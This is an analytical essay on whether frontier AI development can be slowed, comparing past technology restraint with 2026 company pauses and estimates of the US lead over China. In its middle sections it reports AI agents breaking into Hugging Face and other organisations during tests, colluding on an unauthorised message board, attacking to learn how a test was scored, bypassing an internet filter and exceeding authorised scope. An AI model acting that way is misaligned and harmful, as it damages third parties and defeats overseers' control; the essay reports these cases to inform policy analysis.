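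If an earlier technology had caused human extinction, nobody would be here to study that failure, so survivors will always find that past restraint was at least good enough to keep humanity alive.

### What frontier AI has in common with the successes

| Technology | Temptation | Who could build or use it | How easily others could see cheating | Substitutes | Main instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
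| Nuclear weapons | Very large for threatened states | Dozens of states | Fairly easily at declared sites, less so at hidden ones | An ally's protection | Treaty, alliances and threats | Nine holders instead of the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Many states | With difficulty | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Norm, and a treaty without inspectors | Rare use, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
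| Recombinant DNA | Large for scientists | A small number of laboratories | Fairly easily among colleagues | None, but a short wait | Norm, then funding rules | A seven-month pause, then safer research |
| CFCs | Small once substitutes existed | A few dozen producers | Easily, from air samples | Other chemicals | Treaty that national laws carried out | Almost complete success |
| Cloned or edited children | Small so far | Many clinics and laboratories | Not until someone talks | Embryo screening and other fertility treatment | National law and norm | No confirmed clones, three edited children |
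| Mirror life | Small so far | Nobody yet | Unclear | Mirror molecules from chemists | Norm | Nobody has built it |
| Frontier AI | Very large, in money and power | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easily for large projects, hardly for small ones | Narrower AI, for some uses | National disclosure and testing laws | No limit on development so far |

Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. Frontier AI meets the first condition for now, because training takes enormous data centres. But Korzekwa notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. One body can partly decide and enforce within the United States or within China, but no body can do so for both countries.

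AI fails the second condition. Maas observes that past projects were easier to cancel when they needed years of work and had no product to sell along the way. AI companies earn money from every model. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* estimates that a company can train and release a system within a year and recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear power station could. Politicians who block AI will therefore give up benefits that voters can already see.

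Restraint may also have to be more complete for AI than for earlier technologies. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he studied was watertight. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Most people regard the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success, even though five more countries have acquired and kept them since Kennedy's forecast of 1963. Restraint of AI would have failed if it allowed five uncontrolled superintelligences.

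Most of the restraint on nuclear power and medical trials came from domestic law, as did much of the restraint on cloning and edited embryos. In these cases, a country that held back lost money or cures but did not expect a rival to conquer it. Countries also carried out the Montreal Protocol through national laws, and the United States banned CFC spray cans nine years before the treaty. The commercial side of AI resembles these cases. A law that delayed a new chatbot would reduce a country's growth somewhat, and its rivals could not easily turn their extra growth into a threat within a few years.

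The military side resembles nuclear weapons, where domestic law played a small part in restraining them. Two governments gave up weapons of mass destruction without a treaty requiring it, but both thought they no longer needed them. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon renounced biological ones. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops were leaving Angola.

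## Whether a company or a country can slow down alone

In 2026 several frontier developers slowed their own work although no law required it. The best evidence so far on whether one company can slow down alone is what those developers gave up and what their rivals did in the meantime. Neither the United States nor China has tried to slow its whole AI industry, so the answer for countries depends on estimates of how far American developers are ahead and how much of that lead Chinese developers close by copying.

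### A dropped promise and an escape

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise could have left Anthropic as the only careful developer, with the lowest payoff in the two-developer game. The new policy lets it race when competitors are close, which is when the danger is greatest in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

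Yet Anthropic began holding back a model, Mythos, in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His remark appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the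 break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* also appeared in July, and 1,171 people eventually signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down together before the government got involved.

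### OpenAI stops twice

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training on its own in August and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

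On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a staff meeting where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

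Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on a pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. On its own, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, so it can still train as fast as before. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other will too. He also notes that AI shares fell after the executives called for a slowdown.

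OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

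OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and selling it could bring lawsuits. The decision therefore reveals little about whether OpenAI would delay a model that customers could use safely and that was dangerous only as a step towards a stronger one.

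### An accord without penalties

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

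Without penalties, the accord would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, an auditor could give rivals the evidence they need, if they trusted the auditor and saw the findings. Even then, the auditor would be checking a company's controls rather than its speed, because the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

Competitors kept releasing models while others paused, as Martin's prisoner's dilemma would predict. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the accord. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. Meta was a partial exception, because Mark Zuckerberg said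 in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### The announcements of November

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed figures that companies usually keep secret. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and developers usually report its logarithm. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the average (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

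Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can monitor such models better. Unlike a limit on computing, this would still work if training came to need less computing power. But he did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*), so a shared limit would need a shared test.

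On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

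Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would need stronger safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. They also want common standards for the industry. Tech Trenches points out that Altman and Brockman gave no number or timetable and named no body to enforce the limits.

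| Company and time | Promise | Action | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Held Mythos back for four months | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI, August | None about future pauses | Two-week pause in some training, and a longer hold on its largest run | Little except OpenAI's own account |
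| Anthropic, September | To give evaluators access like that of employees | Admitted evaluators, with less access than it promised | METR's published findings, without the evidence that Anthropic removed |
| OpenAI, September | To resume only with better safeguards | Paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model went on sale, but not what ran internally |
| Six companies, 29 September | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed the accord | Little, unless auditors publish their findings |
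| Anthropic, November | To wait at least six weeks, and 14 days after each frontier model | Postponed pretraining and moved staff | A mention of the delay in its prospectus, but not the dates |
| OpenAI, November | To support common limits on superintelligence | Published its perplexity scores | The scores, but not the test behind them |

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus, before it sold shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. This is the best outside evidence for the delay. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asks whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its chips for later stages anyway.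 Another replies that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. Both are guessing, because nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original schedule.

METR's evaluators had more access. They worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that AI abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. But in the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators who saw the computing logs could also verify a training delay or a 14-day wait, though Tech Trenches found no sign in Amodei's essay that anyone was checking the wait.

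### What six weeks are worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

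The difference arises because postponing a training run leaves the company's researchers and most of its chips free to improve methods for the run that follows, whereas the 14-day wait interrupts, with every new model, the loop in which each model helps build the next. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the comparison suggests that a six-week delay to one company's schedule need not delay the world's most dangerous systems by much.

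Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars in its share offering after disclosing it, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's essay, though the essay may have had little to do with the rise because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Still, a company that can delay for six weeks and raise that much money has some freedom to be careful. A six-month delay would probably have let its rivals overtake it. In Gan's model, a lone developer's restraint removes only about a quarter of the risk that a common rule would.

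### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It started from the research group Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's analyst thought the true American lead was about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

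Chinese developers would be much further behind if they couldn't learn from American work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is one form of it. A developer that is a few months behind can also buy the same training data more cheaply, adopt methods that others have paid to test, or steal secrets.

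The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, used computing power to estimate the size of this benefit. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's estimate of seven. The match is encouraging, but the evidence on distillation is thin and comes partly from experiments by DeepSeek. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than distillation alone, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without drafting.

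Other estimates of the lag are similar. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is a rough upper limit, and Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives about six months. Estimates of the gap in computing differ more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, but that ratio compares the two countries, while the ratio of 16 to 1 compares their leading laboratories.

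### Limits on inputs and delays in release

A government could slow its developers by limiting what they put into research, such as computing power or AI assistance. The institute's figures suggest this might shorten the lead less than one would expect. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling contributes equally to the 13-month lead, American laboratories that gave up half their research computing would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4).

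| Computing that American laboratories keep using for research | Advantage | Lead if China could not copy | Lead if copying always recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.3 months | None | 1.6 months |

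The United States could therefore halve its research computing and probably stay ahead, but a cut of three-quarters might erase the whole lead. ChinaTalk doesn't use this arithmetic but similarly expects such limits to erase much of the American lead, though probably not all of it. The last two columns differ because nobody knows whether copying the leader saves a fixed number of months or saves less as the gap narrows.

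A complete American halt would be riskier. Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models, so they might catch up after about seven months. With no one left to copy, they would probably slow down before moving ahead, since catching up on their own would have taken them 13 or 14 months. On these figures, a halt of more than about a year would probably lose the United States its lead.

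Delaying a model's release has a different effect from slowing its development. Suppose American companies keep building models at full speed but test each one for six more months before selling it. Chinese developers then have to learn from models that are six months older. If learning from American models saves them about six months, they lose roughly as much time as the American companies lose in the market, and the gap between the best models each side has built stays the same or grows. This favors testing laws of the kind Congress has considered. But delaying release doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began, and a model that a company holds longer is a better target for thieves.

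### Whether the estimates hold

The estimates could be wrong if Chinese developers depend less on American work than they appear to. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot impressed American observers with its model Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes the model's improvement to design changes and denies that it came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes a mixture of copying and real engineering, and argues that a lag of months can reflect late access to data rather than worse research.

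ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with fewer to discover better methods faster. This seems right on average, but one unusual discovery could matter more than the average. China might also pool its computing power while American companies kept competing with each other. If the American total is nine times China's and five companies share it equally, each has only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project would.

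American companies have tried to make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the protection. Coding agents are harder to protect because customers can see which files they edit and which tests they run, and their abilities are the ones that matter most for automating AI research. Theft of a finished model could bypass all these protections and would give China the results of years of computing, so Anthropic's six weeks of work on security may do more for the American lead than six weeks of training would have.

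Chips are the other uncertainty. Computing rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Since 19 November an American rule has restricted large-scale renting, and some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The Chinese company Zhipu has already delayed its model GLM-5.5, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay the release until 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing.

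However, these controls are weaker than they look, for the same reason that the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead. If China lost a quarter of its computing, the American advantage would grow only from 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1. That is less than half a doubling and would add little more than a month to the American lead. The rule will hurt companies that rely on rented chips, like Moonshot, far more than those with large stockpiles. Middlemen may also find chips to rent in other countries.

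China's own chips are improving but remain scarce. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's processors. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

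### How much room there is

A single American company can probably delay by a few weeks, or at most a few months, before a rival overtakes it. A four-month delay used up much of Anthropic's lead with Mythos, though the company survived. The United States seems able to delay longer. It could probably slow down by three to six months and stay ahead, and it might have close to a year before China overtook it. It would also keep its chips during a slowdown. Parrack argues that this matters more as AI improves, because a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and speed up again if it has to.

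Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but even one year is at the limit of what the United States could do alone. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, so he wants the United States to pause research quickly, use the pause to show China it is serious, and negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

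Governments may also refuse to slow down even when their lead would allow it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that fear of China will make any lead seem too small. A government that wanted to avoid this would have to decide in advance how large a lead is enough, such as nine months, and slow its developers once independent estimates put its lead above that.

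Several events could change these estimates within a year. If the next models from Zhipu and Moonshot arrive late and are further behind than usual, Chinese developers probably depend on American models and rented chips as much as ChinaTalk believes, and the United States has more time. It has less time if a Chinese model does something important before any American model can, or if a developer completes a frontier-scale training run on Huawei chips. For companies, the most useful evidence would be whether an evaluator confirms that Anthropic kept its training on hold until January, and whether Anthropic's customers had moved to Google by then.
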